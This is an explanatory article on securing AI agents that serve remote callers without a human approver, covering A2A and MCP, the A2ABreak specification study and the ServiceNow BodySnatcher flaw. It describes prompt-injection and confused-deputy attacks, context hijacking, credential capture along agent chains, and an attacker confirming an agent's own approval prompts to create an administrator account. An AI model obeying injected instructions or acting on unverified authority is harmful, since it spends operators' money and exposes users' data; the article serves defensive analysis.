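# Security of AI agents that serve remote callers with no human present to approve actions

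## What changes when an agent answers strangers and nobody is there to say yes

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or paying money, and ordinary software carries them out. Most people know agents as assistants that work for the user and ask for confirmation before doing anything serious. Companies also put agents on networks, where other companies' agents, simple programs and members of the public can send them requests at any hour. Much of such an agent's security depends on how it handles actions that staff would normally approve when no staff are present.

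Suppose a furniture retailer sells some of its stock through a partner's online marketplace. At 3 a.m. the marketplace's agent sends the retailer's agent a request to refund a shopper €240 for a table that arrived with a cracked leg.

The marketplace's agent has already read the retailer's Agent Card, a document that states an agent's identity, skills, address and login requirements. It sends the retailer's server a request in plain language and a credential that proves who is calling. The server checks the credential and opens a task, a unit of work with an identifier and a state such as working or completed. Software then gives the language model the request, the retailer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model selects the order-lookup tool, and the software runs it and returns a record showing that the order exists, the marketplace sold it and the amount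 matches. The model next selects the refund tool and fills in an order number, a sum and an account. The payment system receives the call with the retailer's own credential, finds the credential valid, and pays.

During working hours, the software would stop before that last call for an approval step, in which an employee sees the details and clicks yes or no. At 3 a.m. the agent runs unattended, meaning no one is available to answer.

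The retailer's agent is the serving agent, which accepts requests over a network and acts on them with its own tools and permissions. The caller is whoever sends the request, here the marketplace's agent. The operator is the organisation that runs the serving agent and is responsible for what it does, here the retailer. The originating principal is the person whose authority the caller claims to act on, here the shopper, however many agents have passed the request on. This authority is only a claim because the retailer's server has a credential from the marketplace but only a sentence about the shopper.

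### The protocols, and the person they assume

Two open standards could carry this exchange. One is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets an agent discover another and hand it tasks over the web without access to the other agent's memory, tools or internal state. Google introduced A2A in April 2025, and IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August, according to Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* (2025).

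The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to outside tools and data. The application runs an MCP client, which fetches a list of tools from an MCP server and calls the ones the model selects. In the refund, A2A carries the marketplace's request to the retailer's agent, and MCP carries that agent's calls to the order database and the payment system.

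MCP's designers had in mind a person at the client's end. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that governs tool calls, states that there should always be a human who can deny a call, and that applications should show confirmation prompts. In internet standards, "should" marks a recommendation that permits exceptions, so an application that shows nobody a prompt departs from the recommendation but doesn't break an absolute rule. The same text uses "must", which permits no exceptions, when it requires servers to validate inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls.

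The recommendation suits a personal assistant, because one person types the request, owns the data and sees the approval prompt. A serving agent splits those roles between the caller, who writes the request, and the operator, who owns the permissions. The approval prompt, if the software produces one at all, appears on a server where nobody is looking. Sending it to whoever is available means sending it to the caller, who wants the refund and so has a reason to approve it.

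### What an approval step does

An employee who approves a refund does four jobs at once. She checks intent, for example that a complaint about a table leads to a refund for the table and not for the whole order. She supplies authority, because the retailer allows her to approve refunds of that size. She catches errors, such as a misplaced decimal point or an order that a colleague refunded last week. She is also accountable, because the record includes her name and a manager can ask her about the decision later. Employees can do all of this, though they are sometimes careless.

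A single click may do only some of these jobs. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), an unfinished draft published through the Internet Engineering Task Force, says that a confirmation in an agent's own interface does not by itself amount to authorisation. The click has to lead to a grant from the authorisation server, the system that issues credentials, so that other systems can verify it. In the retailer's office, a trainee with no power over refunds can click yes as easily as a manager can. The trainee's click is decent evidence of intent, but however carefully they read the complaint, it doesn't show that they had the authority to approve a refund.

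A login check works when no employee is on duty, and it can do part of the employee's job. It helps most with checking the caller's authority. The login establishes that the caller is the marketplace's agent, and if the credential also carries a scope (the set of actions, objects and amounts it permits), the retailer's software can compare the request with that scope. Kasselman and colleagues build on OAuth, a widely deployed framework that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. An OAuth token can identify both the agent that presents it and the user on whose behalf the agent acts, which would give the retailer better evidence than a statement about the shopper.

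Proof of the calling agent's identity would still not show whether the shopper asked for this refund. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) likewise distinguishes proof of who an agent is from permission to act "right now, for this specific piece of work". A2A requires a login but leaves most of the rules about who may do what to each service's developers.

A login also helps with accountability by putting a verified name in the log. Kasselman and colleagues prescribe an audit record that includes at least the agent's identity, the user or system behind it, the resource, the action requested, the decision and the time. The retailer can reconstruct what happened from this record in the morning, but it won't find a person who judged the refund to be right, because nobody did.

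A login does almost nothing to confirm intent or catch errors. The marketplace's agent can hold a valid credential and still have misunderstood the shopper or picked up a false instruction elsewhere in its work. It can also send the same request twice after a dropped connection, and both copies will arrive with a valid login. A2A allows a serving agent to use message identifiers to detect duplicates but does not require it. Other software can catch some of these mistakes, but the retailer has to write it separately.

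### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

So far everyone in the story has been honest. Two old and well-studied weaknesses show what a dishonest caller could do.

Prompt injection is text in a request or document that a model takes as an instruction, although the person who wrote it had no authority to give one. It works because the operator's instructions, the caller's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier tool calls all reach the model as text in the same context, where nothing reliably separates instructions from material to read. Identra's *What is the confused deputy problem?* recounts a May 2025 case, which it credits to the security company Invariant Labs. Text in a public issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, led an agent to copy data from a private repository into a public pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The person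 who wrote the issue needed no access to the private repository, because the agent had it.

*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than thirty techniques for attacking agents and cites a study in which injections adapted to the defence bypassed it at least half the time. Newer models have since replaced the ones in that study, so the figure is not a current rate.

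A confused deputy is a program misled into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the name in 1988 with what it called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to a billing file that ordinary users could not touch. According to UT Austin's *Confused Deputy*, a user only had to name the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to that file, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The compiler had authority from the user for one file and from the administrator for the other, and nothing in the request distinguished between them.

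A serving agent faces both weaknesses by design. An attacker who wants to reach a personal assistant has to plant text in an email or a web page and wait for the assistant to read it. With a serving agent, the attacker can just send a request, because untrusted text from outside is the service's normal input. According to Semgrep, the Agent Card also makes the agent's address trivial to discover. The agent's tools run with the operator's permissions. Suppose the complaint about the table includes a remark that the retailer's finance department has waived the usual checks and that the money should go to a new account. If the model acts on the remark, that is prompt injection. When the payment system then pays because the retailer's agent is entitled to issue refunds, the agent has become a confused deputy.

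Either weakness can also occur alone. An agent with access to the whole order database may well answer a caller who supplies another customer's order number, even though the caller has injected nothing. Model Context Protocol guidance warns tool builders against the similar mistake of treating a shopping basket's identifier as permission to use the basket. Under that guidance, a server that requires a login should check on every call whether the caller may use that basket. Conversely, an injected instruction that reaches an agent with no consequential tools produces little more than a strange reply.

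Kasselman and colleagues insist that the language model must never have access to the agent's credentials. This prevents an injection from extracting them, but an injection can still cause the model to use them. When the model selects the refund tool, the surrounding software attaches the key.

Semgrep expects agents to bring back capabilities, an older form of access control that Hardy told his story to recommend. A capability is a handle that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. If Tymshare's users had had to give the compiler an open file instead of a file name, none of them could have given it the billing file, because no ordinary user could open that file for writing. Semgrep claims that nobody can confuse a deputy at all in a well-built capability system. This is about right for the choice of object, since a caller with a handle for one order could not steer the agent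 to another. But the claim is too strong if it also covers the action, because a shopper with a valid handle for her own order can still lie about the table leg, and a person or a program has to decide whether to believe her.

### What a service can do when the approver is missing

When a task reaches an action that needs approval and no operator is present, the service can respond in six ways, and it can respond differently to different actions. Developers do not always choose the response deliberately, and some discover which one they have only after an incident.

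- Refuse. The agent declines the refund and says why. This protects the operator's money and puts the cost on honest callers, who have to come back in office hours. Where an authorisation server concludes that a request needs a user's explicit confirmation, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that it either decline or go and get the confirmation.

- Hold the action. The agent records the request and a person decides in the morning. This keeps everything that the employee contributed, at the price of delay, and the software should look at the order again before paying because another channel may have refunded it overnight. Holding used to be awkward in practice. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP implementations commonly kept a paused program waiting on the server while an operator thought. Under the July 2026 revision the server can end its response with a notice that it needs input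 and give the client a continuation value, and any copy of the server can resume when the answer arrives. A push notification to a manager's phone shortens the wait, although a service that can wake its manager is no longer quite unattended.

- Ask the caller. A2A has a task state for this, and a caller that is itself an agent can pass the question further back along its own chain. It is the right response when the caller's side has what is missing, for instance the shopper's consent or a login to the shopper's account. If the missing element is the operator's consent, the question goes to the one party that has no business answering it.

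- Rely on permission given earlier. The retailer might have decided in the afternoon that refunds under €50 may go back to the original card. Or the shopper might have signed a mandate, a record of what an agent may buy or pay on her behalf and within what limits. A person has then exercised judgement, but before the facts were known, so a great deal hangs on how narrowly the permission is drawn. Semgrep points out that A2A does not enforce short lifetimes for tokens and that a payment token may be good for more than one transaction. Kasselman and colleagues describe a narrower instrument for use inside a service, the transaction token, which covers a single transaction and is no longer valid if someone changes the amount.

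- Let a machine decide. A fixed rule can compare the sum with a limit and the account with the one on file. A second model can read the complaint and give an opinion on it, which a rule cannot do, but it then reads the same untrusted text as the first model and an attacker can write for both. In either case the operator remains answerable for a decision that no person took.

- Proceed. For an action that is harmless or easy to undo, such as telling the caller when the shop opens, this is the sensible response and the approval step was probably unnecessary to begin with. The dangerous version is accidental: the software reaches the approval step, has no screen on which to display it, and carries on as though someone had clicked yes.

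## The A2A protocol: what version 1.0 requires of a serving agent and what it leaves open

A2A has one task state for refusing a request and two for asking the caller a question, but none for asking the operator, which the retailer's agent needs to do at 3 a.m.

The current version of A2A is 1.0, which the project froze on 12 March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Google had handed A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) announced its move to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026. Rijo's *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (2026) reports that only five of 22 AI firms use the protocol.

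### One exchange from start to finish

A caller first discovers an agent through its Agent Card, which A2A requires every serving agent to make available. The caller can fetch the card from a fixed address on the agent's domain, look it up in a registry or have someone configure it by hand. An agent can also offer a fuller card to callers who have logged in.

To authenticate, the caller gets a credential elsewhere, for example from an OAuth server, and attaches it to every request. The serving agent must authenticate each request against the requirements in its card. But the card's fields for these requirements are optional, so an agent that states none seems to comply even if it accepts requests from anyone.

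The first message can contain text, files or structured data. A2A labels every message from the caller with the role "user", even if a program wrote it, so the label doesn't show that a person is involved. The serving agent either replies directly or opens a task. It can also assign the task to a context, an identifier that groups the tasks and messages of one conversation so that the agent can use earlier ones.

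While a task runs, the caller can poll for its status, keep a connection open for live updates, or provide a web address where the agent sends notifications. The caller sees the status and results but not how the agent reached them. The agent may also pause the task to ask for something, then resume it when the answer arrives.

A task ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected, and after that it accepts no more messages. The agent can reject a task at the start or later, once it determines that it can't or won't proceed. Rejecting the task is the cautious choice for the retailer, but the marketplace then has to open a new one in the morning.

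### Two pauses, both facing the caller

A task can pause in two states. One is "input required", which the agent uses when it needs more information. In A2A's example, an agent booking a flight has to ask where the traveller wants to go. The caller answers with a new message that includes the same task identifier. The retailer's agent could use this state to ask for a photograph of the cracked leg.

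A task enters the "auth required" state when the agent lacks a permission it needs. The specification's two examples are an agent that needs an OAuth token to call another service and an agent that needs "human approval before a destructive action". The second closely resembles the retailer's problem. The agent must move the task into this state and, unless the parties have settled the details in advance, attach a message explaining what authorisation it needs. The caller can then grant the request, refuse it, negotiate, or contact another person, agent or service.

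If the caller is itself an agent, it passes the request back to its own caller by putting its own task into "auth required". AGNTCY describes the request as travelling along the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. In the refund case, it goes from the retailer's agent to the marketplace's agent, then to the shopper. A developer who followed the example of human approval literally could therefore build a system in which the shopper approves her own refund.

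The specification does not require this outcome. It describes the state as "a fallback path for requesting authorization by passing the responsibility to the client", and it mentions that an agent may instead send a message directly to a human. The retailer's developers can have the agent page a manager, but they have to build that channel themselves, because A2A supplies no message format or task state for it and no record of who answered.

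Because this state is missing, the closest fit while the manager sleeps is "working", which A2A defines as active processing. The agent can add a note that staff will look at the request in the morning, but a calling program may not understand free text. By default, the call that sends a message also stays open until the task ends or pauses, so a refund that sits in "working" from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. would leave the marketplace's agent waiting on an open connection for six hours. More likely, the connection would drop and the agent would send the request again. Only the caller can ask for an immediate reply instead. Another passage of the specification requires the same operation to return immediately in any case, so implementations may well behave differently.

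### Which controls are compulsory

The strongest security rule in A2A is that "Servers MUST implement authorization checks on every A2A Protocol Operations request". A server must run these checks before any database query that could reveal something outside the caller's permissions, and it must list only the tasks the caller may see. A2A is stricter on this point than MCP's new extension for long-running tasks, which, according to Mindgard's *The MUST that Never Made it into MCP's New Tasks Extension*, does not require a server to check who is requesting a task.

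The rule requires an authorisation check, but each agent defines its own authorisation model, which may depend on the user, a role, a project or a customer organisation. If the retailer decides that every logged-in caller may refund every order, its server can check each refund request against that policy, approve them all and still comply with the standard.

| Status in A2A 1.0 | Controls |
|---|---|
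| Mandatory | Encrypt connections in production; authenticate every request; check authorisation on every operation; conceal resources that the caller may not access; validate inputs; receive credentials outside the conversation unless the parties have agreed otherwise |
| Recommended | Verify the server's certificate and at least one signature on its card; limit the rate of requests; log denied requests; keep an audit trail for sensitive operations; bind a credential to the agent that asked for it |
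| Allowed | Sign the Agent Card; detect duplicate messages; accept a context identifier that the caller supplies; expire old contexts; resume work as soon as a credential arrives |
| Left open | Who may do what; what a permission granted mid-task covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it; how long a paused task may wait; how to reach the operator |

A2A 1.0 recommends or allows, but does not require, several controls that would partly make up for the absence of an employee, such as audit trails, rate limits and duplicate detection. An operator who buys an agent "compatible with A2A 1.0" can't assume it has them.

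The Java version of the A2A software leaves developers to decide which tasks each user may access. WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1.0.0.CR2 is released!* (2026) announced in June that the underlying library had gained a hook for authorising this access, which it recommends especially for servers with several customers. The hook gives developers a standard place to put their access rule.

### What a signed Agent Card proves

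Since callers choose an agent by its card, a forged card could send them to an impostor. A2A allows the publisher to sign the card but does not require it, though the Agentic AI Foundation calls an unsigned card a suggestion. To sign a card, the publisher puts its contents into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter, and signs the result with a private key. A caller puts the card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the card's contents since it was signed.

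Checking an agent card's signature protects the caller only if it gets the public key from a source it can trust. The signature may include a web address for downloading the key, so an impostor can sign a false card and supply the address of its own key. A caller can avoid this by keeping a list of keys it already trusts, which A2A permits but doesn't require.

Even a valid signature shows only who published the card. The publisher writes the skill descriptions on it, and A2A has no way to test them. Suppose the retailer's agent passes damage photographs to an outside agent that advertises itself as a specialist in furniture claims. That agent can have a correctly signed card, accept the task, copy the customer's data and return an invented assessment without breaking any of the protocol's rules. An unattended service is unlikely to notice, because nobody reads the assessment before the retailer's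 agent relies on it.

*A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an independent party sign a statement linking a skill to a specific agent, key and validity period. Callers would have to verify this statement using keys from their own trusted list before delegating a sensitive task. This would give them someone to hold accountable for a false claim, though the paper acknowledges that it wouldn't guarantee how the agent behaves during the task.

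Card signing protects callers, so it protects a serving agent only when that agent calls another agent. The retailer learns nothing from it about the marketplace's agent, which needs no card to send a request.

### How A2ABreak searched for gaps

The attestation proposal comes from a wider study at Purdue University and the University of Texas at Dallas. Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn the text of A2A 1.0 into a finite-state machine, which describes every state an exchange can be in and every transition between states. They collected definitions in one pass through the text and rules in another, then used their software to compare the results with the source. This produced 929 statements, of which only 283 helped to describe states or transitions. After the software merged duplicates, the machine had 37 states and 76 transitions. People reviewed the output between stages.

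The software then searched the map for steps that lacked a check. For each suspected flaw, it had to show that the path exists, that a party who obeys the specification can follow it, and that no rule in the text blocks it.

The study assumes an attacker who has a valid login, can't break encryption, and follows every mandatory and recommended rule. It also assumes that all parties switch on every optional safeguard, including signed cards. If an attack still works under these conditions, the standard is missing a control. A careful developer can often add that control, but a product can pass every compliance test without it.

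Five runs produced 17 suspected flaws. The automated check discarded one, and three of the paper's authors reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, set aside one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules already prevented the attack. The reported precision of 73.3% is 11 out of 15, excluding the duplicate. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map. It proposed nine attacks in two runs, and all nine failed the automated check. A complete run of the researchers' system cost about $41 in model fees, an amount attackers can also afford.

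The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of all real flaws that a method finds, and the paper's precision yields this score only if recall is 100%. The reviewers therefore seem to have counted as real only flaws that the software had proposed, so the number it missed is unknown. They were also judging their own system. The study examined the text of the standard and did not attack any running agent.

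Two of the 11 findings concern unproven skill claims and the trustworthiness of signing keys. Others concern live updates that continue after a caller has lost access, tampering with results that arrive in pieces, conflicts between simultaneous requests, and unverified notification addresses. The findings on contexts, identity, scope and waiting are the most relevant to a service with no human approver.

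### Contexts without an owner

A caller can start a new task inside an existing context by supplying the context's identifier, and A2A recommends that the agent use the earlier conversation to give a relevant answer. Lotfi and colleagues found no rule tying a context to the caller who created it, so any logged-in caller who has learned someone else's context identifier could enter that conversation. The agent's reply may reveal what the victim told it. The intruder's messages remain in the history and can affect how the agent handles the victim's later tasks.

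A context can hold past approvals. If a manager approves an exception for the marketplace in the afternoon and the agent keeps that approval in the conversation, another caller who enters the same context at night might benefit from it, even though the manager never considered that caller.

The intruder has to obtain the identifier first. Servers often generate long random identifiers that are hard to guess, but A2A also allows servers to accept identifiers that callers make up, and those may be easier to guess.

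Compliant servers may not have this gap. Lotfi and colleagues read the mandatory authorisation checks as covering only operations on tasks, but the passage refers to "tasks and other resources" and requires a check on every protocol request. A context is plausibly one of those other resources, in which case a compliant server already has to keep the intruder out. However, the passage then lists specific operations, and sending a message into an existing context isn't among them. A developer could easily read the passage as the researchers did, so the text needs fixing even if the broader reading is correct.

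The proposed repair is for the server to record who created each context and reject messages from anyone else, unless the owner has authorised them to join. This would keep other companies out of the marketplace's conversations. It would not keep shoppers out of each other's conversations, because their messages all reach the server under the marketplace's login.

### Identity lost along a chain

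The shared login is part of a larger problem. A2A handles identity in the connection between two agents, not in the messages they exchange, so each agent can verify only the agents it connects to directly. If a shopper's personal assistant contacts a marketplace's agent, which then contacts a retailer's agent, the retailer can verify the marketplace but not the assistant or the shopper.

Lotfi and colleagues describe an attack that combines this loss of identity with the "auth required" state. Suppose an attacker controls the marketplace's agent. The retailer's agent pauses its task because it needs access to the shopper's payment account. Its request passes back through the marketplace's agent to the shopper's assistant, and to her it appears to come from the assistant itself. The protocol gives neither her nor her bank, which would issue the credential, a way to verify which agent requested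 access, how many agents lie in between, or whether the request is genuine. If the credential then travels back along the chain, the marketplace's agent can keep a copy and reuse it.

A2A's main defence is to keep credentials out of the conversation. By default, an agent must arrange to receive them through a separate channel. This blocks simple copying, but the attacker could still alter the shopper's instructions. Agents may also agree to send credentials in messages, though the specification warns that this can expose the credentials to every agent in the chain. At least one commercial product, a gateway policy from MuleSoft, which sells software for connecting business systems, works this way. It returns an "auth required" response when a second token is missing and accepts that token inside a message.

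For such cases A2A recommends binding the credential to the agent that asked for it, so that intermediaries can't use it. Lotfi and colleagues object that nobody can enforce this in a chain of agents, because the protocol never identifies the agent that made the original request.

They propose a signed token that names the originating principal and each agent along the way. Every "auth required" request would have to include this information. The resulting credential would work only at its intended destination and only for the agent entitled to use it. OAuth already has suitable components, and researchers have begun to test ways to pass authority through several agents. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) also argues that agents have no standard way to prove on whose authority they act. It favours verifiable credentials, which are signed claims that a recipient can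 check without contacting the issuer.

A token of this kind would establish that the shopper started the chain, but the retailer would still have to decide whether to give her the money.

### Permissions that grow and questions that never expire

Lotfi and colleagues list "auth scope amplification" as a way for an agent to gain excess privilege, but they describe no attack and propose no specific fix. The passages they cite suggest how it would work. An agent that pauses for authorisation must explain what it needs, but the explanation can be ordinary prose, and no rule limits the request to what the original task requires. An agent asked to check one order could request access to a whole account. The caller might agree in order to get the task finished, especially if it is a program that grants whatever the next agent requests.

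AGNTCY points out that the specification also explicitly leaves undefined what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. The agent might therefore keep its access after the order check and use it for something else. AGNTCY proposes attaching permission to the task instead of the agent. In the refund case, a request for authorisation would then have to include the order, the sum and an expiry time in fields that software can compare with the original task.

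A2A has no time limit for answering a question, although it recommends one of 10 to 30 seconds for delivering a notification. A task in "input required" or "auth required" can therefore wait forever. A caller could open thousands of tasks, leave every question unanswered and tie up the agent's storage. The paper also gives this finding only a line, classing it as a threat to availability. It lists a related deadlock in which agents delegate to one another in a circle, so that each one waits for the next.

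Late answers may be the more serious problem for an unattended agent. An agent may resume work as soon as it receives a credential, but if the shopper's consent arrives three weeks late, the retailer may already have refunded her in another way or closed the complaint. The paper offers no fix for this either, but an operator can address it within the existing rules by rejecting any task that has waited too long.

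### How far a thin protocol can go

A2A's designers left much of this out deliberately. Their stated principles include reusing well-understood standards and following established enterprise practice. OAuth and mutual TLS (where both ends of a connection prove their identity with certificates) have been attacked and fixed for years, and a new permission system would have to go through the same process. A hospital and a furniture shop also need different rules about who may do what, and one standard could hardly cover both. Competing vendors are more likely to adopt a small core, and extensions can add the rest. Two maintainers who presented version 1.0 at AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe (2026) in September described a deliberate preference for maturity over reinvention.

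This is a good defence against the findings on contexts and time limits, because the retailer's server can identify which login created a context and when a task paused. Its developers can therefore enforce ownership and deadlines on their own. Clearer wording in the standard would mainly help developers who hadn't thought to do so.

The defence is weaker at limiting the scope of a permission. An OAuth server can issue a token limited to one order and one amount if both sides use the same terms for orders and amounts. A2A delivers the request for permission as free text, so the marketplace's software has to interpret it to decide whether it is excessive. Two companies can agree on a format between themselves, but this doesn't help an agent meant to serve callers it has no prior agreement with.

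The defence fails on identity. Mutual TLS identifies the agent at the other end of the connection but provides no information about whoever contacted that agent. The retailer can't fix this alone, because every agent in the chain would have to pass on the same evidence in a compatible form. For this reason, Lotfi and colleagues argue that the protocol should define that evidence, and they are right.

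Google, which created A2A, no longer treats a valid OAuth token as enough for its own office software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods* reports that from February 2027 agents will have to connect through new interfaces, one of which has built-in human confirmation for sensitive actions. Google said the older interfaces suited apps "where a valid OAuth token implied user intent". It has also launched a gateway that checks agents' identities against a registry and screens A2A traffic for prompt injection. These controls work around A2A without changing it, which defenders of a thin protocol can cite in its favor, but a caller can't rely on other companies' services having them. Human confirmation is also of little use to a retailer when no staff are at work.

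### Changes since the study

Lotfi and colleagues reported two findings to A2A's maintainers, the ownerless contexts and the loss of identity, with a fix for each. They had tested both fixes, and the one for skill claims, in formal models. In each model, the attack was possible under A2A's existing protections and impossible once they added the missing control. They write that A2A's steering committee has responded and that they are working with it on the specification, but they don't say what it replied. They don't mention the other nine findings in their account of the disclosure.

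Version 1.0 was still the release that the maintainers presented in Amsterdam on 17 September 2026, so the gaps in its text probably remained. Outside the core standard, the project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (May 2026) tries to bring verifiable credentials into the "auth required" state. Its developers warn that they may still make incompatible changes.

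## ServiceNow, 2025: an agent that asked its attacker for confirmation

In 2025 ServiceNow shipped AI agents that let a caller approve its own request. The company sells a cloud platform that large organisations use to run IT help desks and other internal services. Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that a stranger with one widely shared secret and an administrator's email address could make an agent on a customer's system create a new account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation twice, and the attacker supplied it both times.

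AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025 and named the attack BodySnatcher. ServiceNow updated most of the systems it hosts on 30 October, according to The Hacker News (2026). On 12 January 2026, ServiceNow published the flaw as CVE-2025-12420 in the public register of software vulnerabilities, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10 (MITRE, 2026).

### A chatbot that became an entrance for agents

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, responds to an employee's request by starting a matching workflow, which ServiceNow calls a topic. A topic might reset a password or file a support ticket, and it can do only what its developer scripted in advance. Employees can also use the chatbot from Slack or Microsoft Teams, through an interface ServiceNow built for outside programs.

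This interface has to identify both the program that is connecting and the employee who is typing. The program can authenticate with a fixed secret, like a password. For the employee, ServiceNow offers automatic linking, which matches her Slack identity to her ServiceNow account so that the chatbot works with her permissions and she doesn't have to log in again. ServiceNow then relies on Slack to identify her, which is reasonable as long as only the genuine Slack connection holds the secret.

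The company later added AI agents, which choose their own steps, under the name Now Assist. To let other companies' agents reach them through A2A, it built an A2A interface and a set of new connections to the chatbot. AppOmni found that the A2A interface required a ServiceNow account and that nobody could get around this check. But after checking the account, the interface only rewrote each request in the chatbot's format and put it in the chatbot's queue. Someone who could write that format could send the same request through the chatbot's own interface, which didn't require an account.

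A2A's rule that a server must authenticate every request therefore protected the entry point built for A2A, but not the older entry point to the same agents.

### From an email address to an administrator's account

Every customer received the new connections with the same secret, and the secret never changed. Anyone who learned it from one customer's system could use it on any other system where those connections were active. The secret alone was of little use, because the chatbot still treated anyone who presented it as an outsider with no account.

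The secret became valuable because the new connections linked accounts using only an email address, without a password or a second factor such as a code from a phone. A caller who presented the secret and an administrator's email address could act as that administrator for the rest of the conversation. Companies don't treat their employees' email addresses as secret, and many are easy to guess.

Even this did limited damage while the chatbot could only run scripts. AppOmni showed that an attacker could send a message to a human support worker in the administrator's name, for example a request to set up an account for a contractor. But replies went to an address fixed in the system's settings, so the attacker couldn't read any question the support worker sent back, and a careful worker might well have called the administrator.

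With the AI agents, an attacker no longer had to persuade a support worker. In the code behind the A2A interface, Costello found a built-in topic that runs agents. Customers can't open it in the tool they normally use to inspect topics. An agent could run outside testing as long as it was active and the user had permission to run it, so strangers could reach an agent that the company had never offered to anybody. People had generally believed that someone first had to deploy an agent to a channel, such as a chat window, with Now Assist switched on. AppOmni couldn't read all the code involved and inferred some of the intermediate steps, but the attack worked.

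The attacker still needed to find a useful agent to reach. ServiceNow installed example agents along with the product, and one of them had a tool that could create records in any table. On this platform, user accounts and the assignment of roles to users are both stored as records, so the tool could be used to create an administrator, though this wasn't clear from its name. The example agent was also identical at every customer, so an attacker needed to know very little about the victim.

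Costello asked the agent to create an account and give it the administrator role. He put both tasks in one request because he couldn't read the replies, and he relied on the agent to use the new account's details when assigning the role. He then set a password through the ordinary reset function and logged in.

ServiceNow had a sensible default against confused deputies, which the compiler at Tymshare lacked. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* explains that an agent normally runs with the identity and roles of the user who invokes it, so an ordinary employee can't use it to do anything she isn't allowed to do herself. But this default depends on identifying the user correctly. In this case, ServiceNow identified a stranger as an administrator, so the agent ran with an administrator's permissions.

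### The question the attacker never saw

Tools on ServiceNow run in one of two modes. An autonomous tool acts as soon as the agent selects it, while a supervised tool waits until someone confirms. The record-creating tool was correctly set to supervised. In AppOmni's test, the agent stopped for confirmation before creating the account and again before granting it the administrator role.

Both questions went to the preset address, along with the agent's other replies. The attacker didn't need to read them. The attacker waited a short time for the agent to reach the approval step, then sent a message telling it to proceed. The same message worked again when the agent asked about the role.

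The software seems to have worked as ServiceNow intended. According to the company's guidance for agent builders, the setting determines whether to "ask the user for permission to run the action". The user is whoever is in the conversation, and the system had already accepted that this was the administrator. The approval step did not check identity again, so it delayed the attacker by a few seconds and gave ServiceNow's customer no new evidence that the request was legitimate.

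The attacker's consent did none of the four jobs that an approving employee does. The intent it confirmed was the attacker's own. The authority belonged to an administrator who knew nothing about the conversation. No one caught an error, because no one had read the question. For accountability, the system's records would presumably name the administrator, which is worse than naming nobody if it sends investigators to the wrong person. The entry in the vulnerability register accordingly rates the required user interaction as "none", meaning that no one but the attacker has to act, even though the demonstrated attack passed through two approval steps.

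A confirmation is only as reliable as the identity of whoever gives it and the channel it comes through. In this case the identity was false, and nothing connected the answer to the agent's question. If the agent had put a one-time code in its question and required the answer to repeat it, this attacker could not have confirmed, because it could not read the agent's replies. A normal A2A caller can read them, so the code would not stop an attacker with that access. If the agent had sent the question to the administrator by a separate route, such as her phone, she would have known at once that she had not requested the account.

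Asking the user for confirmation is still useful. Suppose an employee asks an agent for a new laptop and the agent is about to order twelve. She is the right person to ask, because she is at her screen and knows what she wanted. Her confirmation protects her and her employer against the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't protect the employer against her, and on a network the caller is the party that most needs checking. Even without a confirmation setting, a language model can let a caller vouch for himself by accepting a stranger's claim to be its owner.

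Some products separate the two kinds of approval. For workflows that employees follow inside the platform, ServiceNow's *In-product experience for agentic workflows* says only designated users can answer questions that need human supervision. Creatio, another business software company, gives builders a choice between "self-confirmation" by the person chatting with the agent and "delegated approval", which is the default.

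Self-confirmation is even riskier when an agent has more privileges than its user. ServiceNow lets a customer give an agent its own fixed identity with elevated roles, and the agent then succeeds even when someone with fewer privileges invokes it. An employee who confirms her own request to such an agent could approve an action she has no right to take, so the approval step can fail even when the platform has identified her correctly.

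### The repairs, and what they leave in place

AppOmni says that ServiceNow responded immediately by replacing the shared secret and removing the example agent. Customers who host the software themselves had to install new versions of Virtual Agent's interface and the agents application. Neither AppOmni's article nor the description in the vulnerability register mentions a change to who may answer a supervised tool's request for confirmation. ServiceNow's later guidance, *Add tools and information to an AI agent*, updated in September 2026, says that supervised tools "use human oversight" but doesn't specify whose.

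ServiceNow fixed the flaw in a week but took another eleven weeks to announce it publicly. The Stack reported that the company emailed its customers on 30 October but kept its advisory on a portal that only they could open. Costello told the outlet that ServiceNow said the delay was to give customers who run their own copies time to install the update.

ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation as of 14 January 2026. This is only partly reassuring, because an attack of this kind would look much like an administrator creating an account, and a company that wasn't looking for one might miss it.

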